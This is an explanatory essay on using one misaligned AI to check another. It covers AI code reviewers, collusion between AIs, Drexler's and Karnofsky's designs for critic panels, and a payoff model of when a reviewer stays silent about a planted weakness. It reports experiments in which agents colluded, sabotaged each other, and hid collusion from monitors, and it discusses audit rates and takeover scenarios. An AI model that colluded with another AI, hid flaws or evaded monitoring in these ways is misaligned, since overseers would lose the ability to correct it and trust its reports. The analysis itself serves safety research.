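# Using one misaligned AI to check another, and why it is worrying

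## What it means for one misaligned AI to check another

Developers often use one AI system to check the work of another. For example, a company may have one AI write its code and a second AI review each change, either approving it or sending it back. The company's engineers used to do the reviewing, but the code now arrives faster than they can read it. If nobody at the company can review the second AI's judgements either, and both AIs came out of training with goals their developers did not intend, then one misaligned AI is the only check on the other.

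The two AIs probably have different goals, so the reviewer may have a reason to expose the writer. The worry is that both might also find it easier to pursue their goals if fewer people checked their work, which would give them a reason to cooperate.

### The terms

An AI is *misaligned* if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. A goal here is a result that the system plans towards using some model of how the world works, and having one doesn't imply feelings or consciousness. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, distinguishes misalignment from incompetence with the example of an AI that trades shares. If it tries to make money for its owner but loses money by misjudging a stock, it is incompetent. Misaligned behaviour is competent behaviour aimed at the wrong thing, more like an employee stealing from the firm than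 one giving a poor presentation. So a coding AI that introduces a bug because it misread the specification has made a mistake, while one that plants a weakness to use later is misaligned. Carlsmith says he has no rigorous test for telling the two kinds of behaviour apart. This is even harder for a code reviewer, because the two changes might be identical line for line.

*Power-seeking* means trying to gain or keep resources, influence or freedom from correction because these help with almost any goal. Plenty of misaligned behaviour doesn't involve it. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends electricity to only one of the two towns it should serve. People could get hurt, but the AI isn't trying to take anything over. It would be seeking power if it broke into other computers for extra computing resources, or resisted the engineers who came to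 take away its control of the grid. His hypothesis, known as instrumental convergence, is that an AI that can plan and has the wrong goals will by default have reasons to seek power, because power is useful for nearly any goal.

The hypothesis has its critics, but Carlsmith gives a toy illustration of it from an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for spotting them, yet both teams learned to take control of the objects. The hiders even learned to lock up ramps they had no direct use for, because the seekers could use them to get past the hiders' defences. Carlsmith acknowledges that it is unclear how much planning this involved.

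*Collusion* is cooperation between AIs, against the wishes of the people responsible for them, that defeats a check. In the code company, the reviewer would be colluding if it approved a change it could tell was harmful, either because the harm served its own goal or because it expected something from the writer in return. Economists and lawyers normally use the word for secret arrangements between competitors, such as price fixing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, uses it more broadly. It may be hard to speak of intent in simple systems. The distinction between colluding with and without communication may also be less clear, because AIs can communicate in ways very unlike ours. Two AIs can also collude without starting out as competitors, if their interests already fit together and people did not want them cooperating. One case in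 the report is pricing software at German petrol stations, which became widespread from 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors, which strongly suggests that the programs had adapted to each other at drivers' expense.

*Disempowerment* means that people lose, lastingly, the ability to decide their own future. A company that loses control of its code is not disempowered in this sense, because it can still shut down the servers, hire outsiders, or go to court. Disempowerment would mean that such remedies had permanently stopped working for nearly everyone.

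### Three arrangements

The code company is only one version of the set-up. Below, the *checking AI* is the one whose reports, vetoes or rivalry are meant to restrain another AI, the *checked AI*.

In the simplest case, a developer appoints one AI to supervise others. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, did this when it had 1,000 agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) reproduce a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that a classifier examined every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed each of the team's actions. The agents also worked in sealed environments with no internet access, because Anthropic does not think any single layer of defence can contain such a team. Supervision here goes only one way, the supervisor has a different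 job from the agents, and the developer can choose what to build it from.

Copies of one model can also review each other. This is convenient because the company needs only one model, but if training gave the writer a wrong goal, it presumably gave the reviewer the same one. In a later essay, Carlsmith distinguishes between trusted and untrusted labour. Labour is trusted if one can assume that whoever supplies it, such as a human or a very weak AI, isn't scheming against the safety effort. His standard example of untrusted labour is another copy of the AI under oversight. He thinks that relying on untrusted labour to oversee superintelligent systems would be "extremely dicey". Copies can be a poor check even when their goals are fine. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a paper on enforcing rules among AI agents, cites Anthropic research in which agents built on the same model made correlated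 choices, so many of them tended to repeat the same poor decision.

Finally, AIs can check each other without anyone arranging it, though this also means that nobody is in a position to adjust the check. AIs from different developers work for different customers and compete for the same money and computing power, so if one tries to take too much, the others may get in its way. People who find this reassuring tend to have human society in mind, where companies and states that don't much trust each other still restrain each other. A world with several AIs of comparable power, none of which dominates, is usually called *multipolar*.

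Real cases mix these. A company might have one developer's model review code that another developer's model wrote. The reviewer is then an appointed supervisor and also, in a loose sense, a rival.

### Three outcomes

The check may work even if the reviewer's goals are bad, as long as exposing the writer serves them. The reviewer flags the planted weakness, and a person reads the report and acts on it. That person must still have the authority to act and must understand the report well enough to know that it's true.

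The AIs may instead work together against people. The reviewer lets the weakness through, which gives both AIs some freedom. The company sees a clean record of approved changes, and at least for a while, this looks the same as if the reviewer had found nothing to report.

The remaining possibility is that the AIs fight and people get hurt in the process. The AIs restrain each other, in a way, but they do it through sabotage and counter-sabotage of systems that people depend on. Someone who asked only whether the AIs would collude would miss this possibility.

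Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which groups of Claude agents produced small versions of both bad outcomes, collusion and sabotage. According to *Guardrails Between Agents*, the collusion came from agents that set prices. The technology site Machine describes the sabotage in *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026). Researchers gave several agents access to one computer system and told each to move the same piece of software into a different programming language. At first, none of the agents knew that the others existed. Within four hours of noticing one another, they had concluded that the others were interfering on purpose and begun fighting, and they ended up killing each other's processes.

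It would be a stretch to call these agents misaligned in the sense above, because they were trying to follow the researchers' instructions, which were incompatible. So the experiment is weak evidence about how AIs with secret goals of their own would behave, though it is better evidence that it takes very little to start a fight between agents.

### Where the worry comes from

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, released his report in April 2021, and a preprint followed in 2022. He argues in six steps that power-seeking AI could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He first estimated the chance of this at about 5%, and had raised his estimate to more than 10% by May 2022.

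Some earlier discussion of the danger assumed that a single AI would come to dominate the world, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a unipolar scenario. Carlsmith thought this too narrow, because what matters is whether people still have a say, and many competing AIs could shut them out as thoroughly as one could. He points out that no single human rules the world, yet this hasn't helped chimpanzees much. He describes the human position as "tenuous" once basically all of the most capable AIs are seeking power in misaligned ways and those same AIs drive most of the world's scientific, technological and economic growth.

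He says little about relations between the AIs. In section 6.3 of the report, on competition for power, he observes that a misaligned AI might have other misaligned AIs "to contend (or, perhaps, cooperate) with". In 6.3.1 he lists coordination among the things that could help an AI gain power, mainly because copies of one system might share information and act together much better than human groups do. He adds in parentheses that one can even imagine AIs with "fairly different objectives" coordinating against humans. In neither place does he explain how such AIs would reach an understanding or why they would stick to it. He presents the scenario as conceivable and doesn't separately estimate how likely it is.

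He also distinguishes seeking power from getting it, which depends on both the AI's abilities and how much opposition it meets. An AI that seeks more computing power has to buy, steal or build it, and modern chip factories cost billions. How useful its hacking skills are depends on the computer defences of the time. An AI that outperforms the best individual workers may still be less capable than large organisations with good technology, which could include AIs that do behave as intended.

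The checking AI affects that second factor. Other misaligned AIs could make a grab for power harder by opposing it or easier by helping with it, and no one can tell which they would do from the number of AIs in the world.

### Why the question is practical in 2026

When Carlsmith wrote, using AIs to supervise other AIs was mostly a proposal. It is now an ordinary part of software work because, as he says in his later essay, there isn't enough human labour to review everything an AI does, and human review would often be too slow even if there were.

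At Anthropic, for example, Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, reports that daily changes to Anthropic's main shared code store, which is separate from Claude Code's, rose from about 2,500 in May to more than 30,000 in September. Nobody can read that much line by line. For Claude Code, a second agent reviews each change before the author submits it. Several agents then look for bugs in parallel, others vote on whether each finding is real, and a separate security review can block the change. A classifier then rates the change's risk and determines whether zero, one or two people must approve it. The team wants most changes to go in with at most one human involved, who may be the author. *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (InfoQ, 2026) highlights the team's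 claim that nobody keeps a complete picture of the codebase in their head.

This is still far from the company at the start of this section. Some parts of the code always need a person's approval, automated tests run on everything, new features go to Anthropic's own staff first, and engineers can undo a bad change quickly. But the reviewers are copies of the model that wrote the code. A developer who blogs as paddo makes this complaint in *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), citing personal logs in which a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had passed and found a serious bug in 29. This suggests that a different model notices things a copy doesn't, though one developer's logs can't establish a general rate, and the bugs were presumably honest mistakes.

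The shift has also happened outside AI companies. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized business software firm whose management had asked them to double their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the volume of proposed changes roughly tripled, while the number of human reviewers grew by only half. The share of changes that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human review also got thinner, with the share of changes on which a person wrote at least one review comment falling from 39% to 21%.

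Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of changes that the firm later had to undo declined slightly, and on the Claude Code team it fell by more than 40% between June and September, according to Wang. These results are real and explain why companies keep going in this direction. He and colleagues warn that such figures miss some defects, and they miss more when the AIs are misaligned. Engineers undo a change when somebody notices a problem with it. If the AI that wrote the code and the AI that reviewed it both had a use for a hidden weakness, the weakness could stay in the code for months while the change counted as a success.

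## Why one misaligned AI might expose another

A weakness that one AI plants in a company's code survives only if the AI reviewing the code lets it through. Even a misaligned reviewer might not, because it may care even less about the goals of the AI that planted the weakness than about its developers' goals.

### Two accidental goals are probably different goals

Nobody picks a misaligned AI's goals on purpose. Training produces them by accident, and it could produce a wide range of them, because an AI can do good work for all sorts of reasons. If training in effect draws a goal at random from that range, two misaligned AIs are unlikely to draw the same one, as Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* points out. (Redwood is a non-profit AI safety group, and a schemer is an AI that hides its misalignment while it works towards its own ends.)

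Suppose the writer wants to run as many copies of itself as it can, and the reviewer wants to calculate ever more digits of pi. Both need computers. If the writer took over, it would fill the computers with copies of itself and might leave none for the reviewer. That would be about as bad for the reviewer as for people, and the planted weakness is a step towards it. So the reviewer has a reason to report the weakness even though it doesn't care about the company.

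*Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* (Finnveden, 2025) treats the same conflict as bargaining. If all AIs shared one goal, and both AIs and people valued each extra unit of resources as much as the last, the two sides would have nothing to trade, because any gain for one would be a loss for the other. If the AIs have different goals, an individual AI might do better by siding with people. Finnveden notes that people and misaligned AIs start from a similar position, because both find it hard to make credible promises. He thinks a decent amount of human effort could plausibly tip an AI towards cooperating with people instead of with other AIs.

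Whether one misaligned AI would expose another depends heavily on the goal it accidentally acquired. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, asks in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022) whether AIs will tend to have "indexical" goals, which refer to the AI that has them. An AI that wants high reward for itself gains nothing directly when a different AI takes over. One that wants high total reward for all AI systems gains from almost any AI takeover, so two such AIs would be allies without having communicated. Karnofsky compares them to people willing to die for their country. Redwood Research expects many misaligned AIs either to have clearly self-regarding goals or to be unsure what they would want after more reflection, which should make them unsure about each other as well.

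Models that aren't copies of each other may still acquire similar goals by accident, because developers train them on similar text and tasks. Even if their goals differ, the reviewer must also expect to do better by reporting the other model than by keeping quiet.

### Drexler's conditions

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the most detailed argument that collusion among very capable AIs would be fragile. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was answering people who thought it hopeless to have untrustworthy AIs check each other because the AIs would cooperate. Section 20 is about "oracles", AIs that only answer questions. Drexler grants that each oracle may have a reason to deceive, and looks for ways to arrange them so that people can trust their answers. He restated the argument in a 2025 essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, where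 he recalls that Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer, urged him to publish the idea around 1990.

Suppose a company asks an AI whether some code is safe, then shows the answer to a panel of AI critics. The code has a weakness, and the AI that answered aims to keep the weakness there.

A weakness is less likely to stay hidden when there are many critics, because every critic able to spot it has to keep quiet. If each of these critics has a 90% chance of keeping quiet, independently of the others, ten would all stay silent about 35% of the time, and fifty about 0.5% of the time.

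Drexler also wants a system in which collusion fails unless every AI takes part. Unlike a price-fixing cartel, which can survive a few members who undercut it, a lie about code would probably fail if one critic pointed to the relevant line and explained what it does, as long as the company takes a single warning seriously.

The critics should have different origins, which for Drexler means different histories and objectives, some of them opposed. The 35% figure depends on this, because ten copies of one model might all speak up or all keep quiet, in which case the other nine add nothing to the first. Different origins also prevent a would-be colluder from predicting a critic's choice based on what it would do in the critic's place.

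Drexler added limited contact to the list in 2025. It means that information passes only through a few channels the designers chose. The colluder then has trouble finding out whether a critic would cooperate before proposing collusion. If it misjudges the critic, the proposal could expose it.

Limited memory makes collusion harder to sustain. Drexler proposes applying a fixed model to each problem afresh, so that a critic makes one decision without knowing what happened last time or seeing most of what the other AIs do. Such a critic can't return a favour, and nobody can punish it later for refusing to collude.

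The colluder's plans are unreliable when the AIs know different things. Designers can tell each system only what it needs for its own task, so the colluder may not know how many critics there are or what they have been told. Even if two AIs know enough to collude, each also has to know that the other does.

Drexler's last ingredient is a set of critics whose task is to find fault, such as auditors or red teams (groups that attack a system to find its weak points). These critics are supposed to look for hidden weaknesses, so a critic that stays silent about one is failing by the standard its developers trained it on.

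The argument is stronger because most of these measures take little extra effort. A company that wants good answers already has reason to collect competing proposals and have somebody criticise them, and fixed models give steadier results. Drexler also considers a worst case in which superintelligent AIs, though almost isolated, deduce that others like them exist and decide to cooperate. He replies that AIs this clever would also deduce that the panel contains systems unlike them, including hostile judges, and would see that deception was risky or infeasible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, disagrees. According to *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), one of his concerns is that AIs with different goals could cooperate closely enough to function as one.

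### Only two AIs, working for months

A code writer and its reviewer are a long way from Drexler's panel, and about half of his conditions don't carry over.

With only one reviewer, there is no protection from numbers, so a 90% chance of silence stays at 90%. Limited memory also offers little protection, because the reviewer judges thousands of changes and the writer sees what happened to each one. Drexler himself lists repeated decisions with observable actions among the conditions that help collusion. The company could wipe the reviewer's memory after every change, but a reviewer that remembers the codebase is more useful, and the code would still contain traces of earlier decisions.

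Limiting contact between the two AIs is difficult because the reviewer has to read what the writer produces, and the company can't close that channel without giving up the review. Differences in what the AIs know also shrink over time, since an agent that works in one place for months can find out which model reviews its changes and roughly how often a person checks them. The company can still keep some things from both AIs, such as which changes it will pick for a closer audit.

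Some of these advantages remain when there are only two AIs. The reviewer can still have a different origin from the writer, if the company is willing to pay for one from another developer. Collusion is still fragile, because a single report is enough to end it. The developer can also still reward the reviewer for exposing errors, but only where somebody can tell a true report from a false one. These advantages are much weaker than the full list, and a company that uses a copy of the writer as its reviewer loses the first one.

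Drexler might well accept this, since he was writing about question-answering systems. His answer to long-running agents, in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, is largely to avoid giving them the whole job. Some AIs would compete to propose plans, and people would choose among the plans with advice from other AIs that compete to find problems. Specialised agents would carry out the steps, while other systems monitored budgets and milestones and reported to people. This would restore much of the panel. But companies would have to give up the convenience of an agent that completes a whole project by itself, and find people with the time to choose among plans.

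### The comparison with human society

People who draw comfort from human society expect checks to arise without much design, unlike Drexler's. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of several people Open Philanthropy asked to review Carlsmith's report, made this his main objection. In *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), he describes human society as "a collection of depraved agents" that keep each other in check by competing. He offers China as an example of a very misaligned agent, with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. He worries about China but observes that it hasn't taken over the world. Amazon has a great deal of power and goals that differ from the public's, yet society more or less keeps it doing useful work.

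Aschenbrenner expects the same of AIs. Any dangerous system would appear in a world already full of other capable systems, and people could set some of these against it, for instance to counter its hacking or disinformation. He thinks this is easier than alignment in general, because telling one system to fight another is fairly simple. American and Chinese military AIs, for example, would have been built to oppose each other, and it would take an extreme failure for them to join forces. For people to lose control, many AIs would have to go wrong in similar ways and deceive people together from the start, despite plenty of opportunities for one of them to defect. Two developments would worry him: long-lasting deception by many AIs at once, and one AI suddenly becoming far more capable than everything around it.

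Carlsmith's most direct reply is a new version of his chimpanzee comparison. He imagines powerful AIs that each try to maximise clicks on a different website, with none strong enough to dominate the others. If people can no longer compete with any of them, the future will be about clicks. Colonial powers also held each other in check, but this did little to help the people they ruled. Human society is reassuring partly because the people doing the restraining and the people being protected have roughly the same abilities.

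He also doubts that telling one misaligned AI to fight another is so simple. The first AI's owners would have to control what it could do and what it stood to gain, which is close to the alignment problem they had failed to solve. They would also want it to win, so they would be tempted to give it more resources and autonomy.

Carlsmith is more favorable to the narrower idea of one AI truthfully exposing another. He thinks it would help if people could find adequate incentives for it, and that they should try. But he groups it with other ways of constraining misaligned AIs as a "temporary fix, if it works at all", because he expects AIs to keep getting more capable. He also separates three possibilities that Aschenbrenner tends to treat as one: that AIs are all misaligned, because nobody has learned how to align them; that they all deceive people, each for its own reasons; and that they cooperate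 with each other. The first two don't require the third, and Carlsmith doesn't assume it. While AIs are not yet overwhelmingly powerful, he expects complicated trading and bargaining between them and people, with no single bloc of AIs on the other side, and he finds this reassuring. He and Aschenbrenner disagree less about whether AIs would betray each other than about how much good it would do.

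### Karnofsky's checks and balances

Some people have tried to turn the comparison with society into a plan. According to *Cooperation with and between AGIs*, the Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future* expresses the hope that a variety of AIs could reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution. In his essay, Karnofsky applies the idea to a single developer, an imaginary company called Magma that is about to build very powerful AI. He thinks Magma should make AIs with different abilities and incentives a central part of its defences.

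*High-level hopes for AI alignment* borrows an analogy from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. An eight-year-old has inherited a company worth $1 trillion and must hire an adult to run it. Some candidates are honest and some want to steal the money, and the child can't easily tell which is which. But perhaps the child can have the candidates criticise one another, and then only need to check some basic facts.

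AIs may be better placed than people to criticise in this way. Karnofsky argues that a checking AI may think like the AI it checks. It needs only whatever unusual abilities let the other AI see an opportunity to deceive people, and doesn't have to be smarter than people in general.

His most detailed example of how this could work is computer security. A misaligned AI might find a software flaw and not report it, because the flaw could be useful later. But if a developer trains an AI purely to find and patch flaws, reporting one earns it more reward than almost anything else it could do, and hiding flaws makes it look incompetent. Hiding a flaw becomes even less attractive when there are several such AIs and each must find something the others missed to get even a middling score, because another AI will probably report it. A lone reviewer would have less incentive to report what it finds.

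Magma could also vary its AIs in other ways. Some could be penalized heavily for false alarms, and others for missing a problem that was discovered another way. Some could have access to the checked AI's internals while others saw only its output, and some could have random pieces of information withheld. Magma might act on a single warning from an AI that rarely raises false alarms. With less reliable AIs, it could become more cautious as the number of warnings grew. These checks don't have to be perfect, because even a small increase in the chance of getting caught could make deception much less worthwhile.

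Karnofsky acknowledges that if one adult tells the eight-year-old that another is lying, and the other denies it, the child may have no idea whom to believe. He thinks that if many disputes can't be settled, that would at least be good evidence of misalignment. He considers it a major open question whether collusion would make the whole approach fail, and he worries that checks which work at first could stop working as the AIs improve. He expects some benefit even from colluding AIs, since they would still report genuine flaws while hiding the most important ones. That benefit is small, because the hidden flaws are the ones that matter for a takeover. *Response to Holden’s alignment plan* objects more broadly that his tools resemble those people have already used to build institutions, and that few of those institutions have reduced the risk of human extinction or similar disasters.

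### Giving each generation different goals

An AI that is too weak to take over may still help a later one take over. It could quietly do poor safety research, or fail to report problems in its successor's work. It only has a reason to help if the successor will do something for it in return, or wants the same things.

*Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* proposes to remove the shared goal. Developers would vary parts of training that may shape an AI's early goals, such as its architecture, the order of its data, or the random numbers that set its starting state, while still trying to give every generation the same intended goals. If this failed, the new AI would be misaligned with the old one as well as with people, so the old AI would gain little by helping it take power. An older model reviewing a newer one's code would then have less reason to ignore problems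 it found.

The older AI's other options aren't very good either. Redwood Research considers AIs with no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, either themselves or through a successor they had shaped. Such an AI could hope that a later one would reward it. Redwood compares it to someone in a besieged city who considers betraying the city in the hope that the conquering army will be grateful. Some traitors have been rewarded for this and others haven't. The AI can't agree on terms with a successor that doesn't exist yet, whereas people can make it an offer today. The AI could also try to give its successor its own goals during training, but it would have to do so in secret, and its developers had failed to give it the goals they wanted even while working openly.

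The proposal's main weakness is that nobody knows whether cheap changes to training would change an AI's goals. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs* concedes that the task may determine those goals regardless of the training procedure. For example, a personal assistant might end up wanting to help its user however its developers shuffled the data. Larger changes might work better, but they cost more, and a developer that overhauls its training loses some of what it learned about making the last model safe. The proposal is also aimed at AIs waiting for a successor. It does less about two powerful AIs that exist at the same time, can study each other, and could take over together. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* expresses noticeably more concern that such AIs would choose each other over people.

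## When keeping quiet pays better than reporting

Suppose an AI reviewing a company's code finds a weakness that the code's writer planted. The reviewer doesn't care about the company or share the writer's goal. It can report the weakness and take whatever reward the company gives it, or approve the change and hope for a share of what the writer gains.

### The reviewer's calculation

Let r be what a report is worth to the reviewer. The company might keep it running for longer, say, or give it computing time for a project of its own. Approving the change means joining a bid for power with a prize worth V, and the writer promises the reviewer a share s of it. The bid succeeds with probability p. If it does, the writer keeps its word with probability k. If the bid fails, people find out what the reviewer did and retrain it or switch it off, which costs it c. Silence pays better than reporting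 when

p·k·s·V − (1 − p)·c > r

In an invented example, the prize is worth 100, the reviewer is promised a share of 0.4, it loses 20 if the bid fails, and it gets 10 for reporting. Only the ratios between the prize, the loss and the reward matter. If the reviewer trusts the writer completely (k = 1), silence is worth 40p − 20(1 − p), which is more than 10 when p is above 0.5, so the reviewer keeps quiet if it thinks the bid will probably work.

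If the reviewer thinks the writer is as likely as not to cheat it afterwards (k = 0.5), the bid needs a better than 75% chance of success before keeping quiet is better for the reviewer than reporting. The company can get the same protection even if the AIs trust each other completely, by raising the reward for a report from 10 to 25.

| Case | Silence pays better if p is above |
|---|---|
| V = 100, s = 0.4, c = 20, r = 10, k = 1 | 0.50 |
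| The same, but k = 0.5 | 0.75 |
| The same, but r = 25 | 0.75 |
| The same, but k = 0.5 and r = 25 | never |
| The same, but V = 10,000 | 0.0075 |
| The same, but V = 10,000 and k = 0.5 | 0.015 |

The formula probably understates how bad betrayal is for the reviewer. It assigns a cheated reviewer a value of zero, but a writer that has just seized power might well delete the reviewer. If a cheated reviewer instead loses 20, the same as in a failed bid, then at k = 0.5 it never does better by staying silent than by reporting, even if the bid is certain to succeed.

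But a prize of 100 is only ten times the reward. For an AI that wants as many resources as it can get, control of the world could be worth far more than any reward a company would offer. If V is 10,000, the reviewer keeps quiet once the bid has about a 0.75% chance of success, and distrust only raises that threshold to 1.5%. Anyone who expects misaligned AIs to expose each other out of distrust is also assuming that the prize isn't enormous compared with what they'd gain by reporting or lose by failing.

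Nobody has measured most of these quantities for a real AI. V and s depend on a goal that the developers don't know about, and k depends on what the reviewer believes about the writer. The reviewer also decides using its own estimates, so if it overrates the bid's chances, it might join one that people would easily have stopped.

People probably have the most control over p. Carlsmith considers an AI that needs only five bad actions to escape, while its overseers check one action in a thousand. All five go undetected 99.5% of the time. Even if audits always caught planted weaknesses, a company would have to audit about 13% of all changes, picked at random, to cut the chance that five bad changes all go undetected to 50%. Anthropic's main code repository receives more than 30,000 changes a day, so its staff would need to carefully audit nearly 4,000 of them daily.

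The formula also assumes that an AI behaves better when it has more to lose, and the evidence for this is weak. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told AI agents that someone would monitor their behaviour, their thoughts, or both. The agents generally colluded a little less. But agents that the researchers had prompted only implicitly to collude did so significantly more when told that their thoughts would be monitored, and their written reasoning looked no more suspicious than before. This suggests that a company shouldn't assume its reviewer does this calculation carefully, though it doesn't show that AIs would ignore a real penalty, because a warning about monitoring isn't a penalty.

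### Carlsmith's two best options

Carlsmith makes the same comparison more generally in a series of essays on how to solve the alignment problem. An AI goes rogue, meaning it seeks power in ways people didn't intend, when its best rogue option looks better to it than its best non-rogue option. He thinks earlier writing on the subject, including his own 2021 report, was too vague about this. An AI can have some reason to seek power and still have better reasons not to.

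His example is an employee who considers hacking into her company's payment system to steal money. Her choice depends on how much she wants the money, how likely she is to get away with it, how much she minds the hacking itself, how bad it would be to get caught, and how content she is with her job. Most of these match a term in the reviewer's calculation. The money corresponds to the promised share of the prize, getting caught to c, and her contentment to r.

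The calculation leaves out how much the reviewer minds the hacking, which Carlsmith calls inhibition. We can include it by subtracting a fixed amount from the value of the bid, whether or not the bid succeeds. This has the same effect as raising the reward for reporting by that amount. If the reviewer's dislike of approving a harmful change is worth 15, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75, just as it does when the company raises r from 10 to 25. A reviewer could therefore want power and still be fairly safe because it hates lying. Carlsmith warns that inhibition matters less for an AI so capable that it has many ways to take over, because it can probably find one that avoids whatever it dislikes.

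Such an AI doesn't need to worry much about failure either. When p is close to 1, the term with c almost disappears and the reviewer only has to compare its share of the prize with the reward. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments about AI risk focused on this case, a superintelligent AI that can take over very easily, and so left out most of the calculation. He finds it much less clear that going rogue would be rational for an AI that might fail.

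The case for going rogue is harder to make when it involves a partner. AIs with different values have to split what they win, so each gets less than it would alone. Carlsmith adds that anyone who predicts a joint bid for power should explain why the AIs would choose each other over a deal with people that left people a real share of power. Such a deal is another possible source of r for the reviewer.

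### What a report has to be worth

Economists have studied the same problem inside firms. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1986) modelled a firm in which a principal owns the firm, an agent does the work, and a supervisor watches the agent for the principal. The agent knows whether the work is easy or hard, but the principal doesn't. If the work is easy, the agent can claim that it's hard, put in less effort and still collect the pay for a hard job. Sometimes the supervisor finds proof that the work is easy. The supervisor can hide this proof but can't forge it, so the agent may offer the supervisor a bribe to report finding nothing.

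The agent will pay up to what the secret is worth to it. If that's $1,000, offering the supervisor a $500 bonus for an honest report won't prevent bribery, because the agent can offer $600 and still come out ahead. To rule out bribery, the principal has to make an honest report worth at least as much to the supervisor as the agent would pay to suppress it. The principal can also make the secret less valuable to the agent, for instance by reducing the extra pay for hard jobs.

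If the plan has an even chance of success and the reviewer fully trusts the writer, a promise of 40% of the prize is worth 10 to the reviewer, the same as the reward for reporting. But the writer gets nothing if the reviewer reports it, so it would still gain by offering much more. An offer of nearly the whole prize would be worth almost 40 to the reviewer, and the company would have to raise the reward to match. The company may do better to shrink the prize by restricting the writer's access. If the prize is worth only 50, the original offer of 40% needs a 75% chance of success to match the original reward.

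In Tirole's model, the agent and supervisor can rely on their side deal, which corresponds to k = 1. But the writer AI can only promise something it doesn't own yet, which helps the company, at least if the two AIs have no good way to make their promises binding.

The model also assumes that the principal wants to know the truth. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) points out that in a team of AIs, the principal may also be a language model. If the reviewer reports the weakness to a managing AI that has its own use for it, the reviewer may get no reward.

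A supervisor can also avoid finding anything to report. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended Tirole's model to an agent who pays the supervisor in advance not to look. They found that the principal can ignore such bribes when supervision costs little and is likely to turn something up. Searching thousands of code changes for a well-hidden weakness is expensive and unlikely to find it. A reward for reports may then do little, because a reviewer that only skims the code will seldom have anything to report, and at worst it will look incompetent.

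Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, worked out what it takes to keep an AI auditor checking another AI's work. They start from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 description of crime as a calculation about gains, punishments and the chance of getting caught. In their model, a solver answers questions and an auditor decides whether to have an answer checked more thoroughly. The auditor earns a reward for catching a bad answer, but loses some reward for every audit and more for a false alarm. If the solver is nearly always honest, the auditor loses more by auditing than it gains, so it stops, and the solver then has a reason to cheat again.

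Each side is indifferent between its options, so that neither gains by changing, when

share of honest answers = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm)

share of answers audited = solver's gain from cheating / (solver's pay for a good answer − its pay for one the auditor catches)

Suppose the auditor gains 10 for a catch, and loses 1 for each audit and 5 for a false alarm. At equilibrium, the solver is then honest 60% of the time. If the solver gains 2 by cheating, and getting caught leaves it 10 worse off than a good answer would, the auditor checks 20% of answers. Doubling the solver's penalty halves the auditing to 10%, but the solver is still honest only 60% of the time, because that rate depends on the auditor's payoffs. Doubling the auditor's reward for a catch raises honesty to 76%, so at this equilibrium the company does better to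 increase the auditor's reward than the solver's penalty.

Agarwal and colleagues note that the balance isn't stable and that training may never reach it, so they adjust the rewards during training. When they trained a small language model to write code and another to check it, this reduced confident wrong answers on programming tests by up to 52%. But in their paper an "incentive" is whatever training makes more likely, whether or not the model thinks about its rewards. A reviewer that already has a hidden goal might pursue something quite different from the points its developers award.

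### Whether people can outbid a share of power

The reward people must offer for a report depends heavily on the reviewer's estimate of the bid's chance of success. With the original numbers and full trust, silence is worth 10 to the reviewer if that chance is 50%, 16 if it is 60%, and 34 if it is 90%. A company that makes success doubtful can therefore get honest reports for a smaller reward.

The writer can raise its offer too. If the company increases the reward to 25, the writer can bring the threshold back down to 0.5 by promising the reviewer 70% of the prize instead of 40%. Carlsmith expects that a "bidding war" like this with a group of other AIs could drive up what people have to pay. The writer promises resources it doesn't have, so it gives up nothing unless the takeover succeeds. The company has to pay out of what it owns, but it can pay today. That should appeal to a reviewer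 that cares mainly about the near future, since taking over takes time.

The reviewer also has to believe the company's offer. If it thinks an offer of 25 has a 40% chance of being genuine, the offer is worth only 10 to it. Carlsmith notes that people have already made false offers to AIs in some early experiments. But he is fairly optimistic about credibility, because a capable AI should be good at telling what's true, which helps people when their offer is sincere.

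He argues that offers work best on an AI that gets most of what it wants from modest resources. Suppose the reviewer mainly wants a few hundred copies of itself to keep running. A large company could afford that, and 40% of the world would add little. An AI that wants to calculate ever more digits of pi is much harder to win over, because it can always use another computer. If it were certain to receive 40% of the world's computers for keeping quiet, people would have to offer it as many for speaking up, which would give away much of what they were trying to protect.

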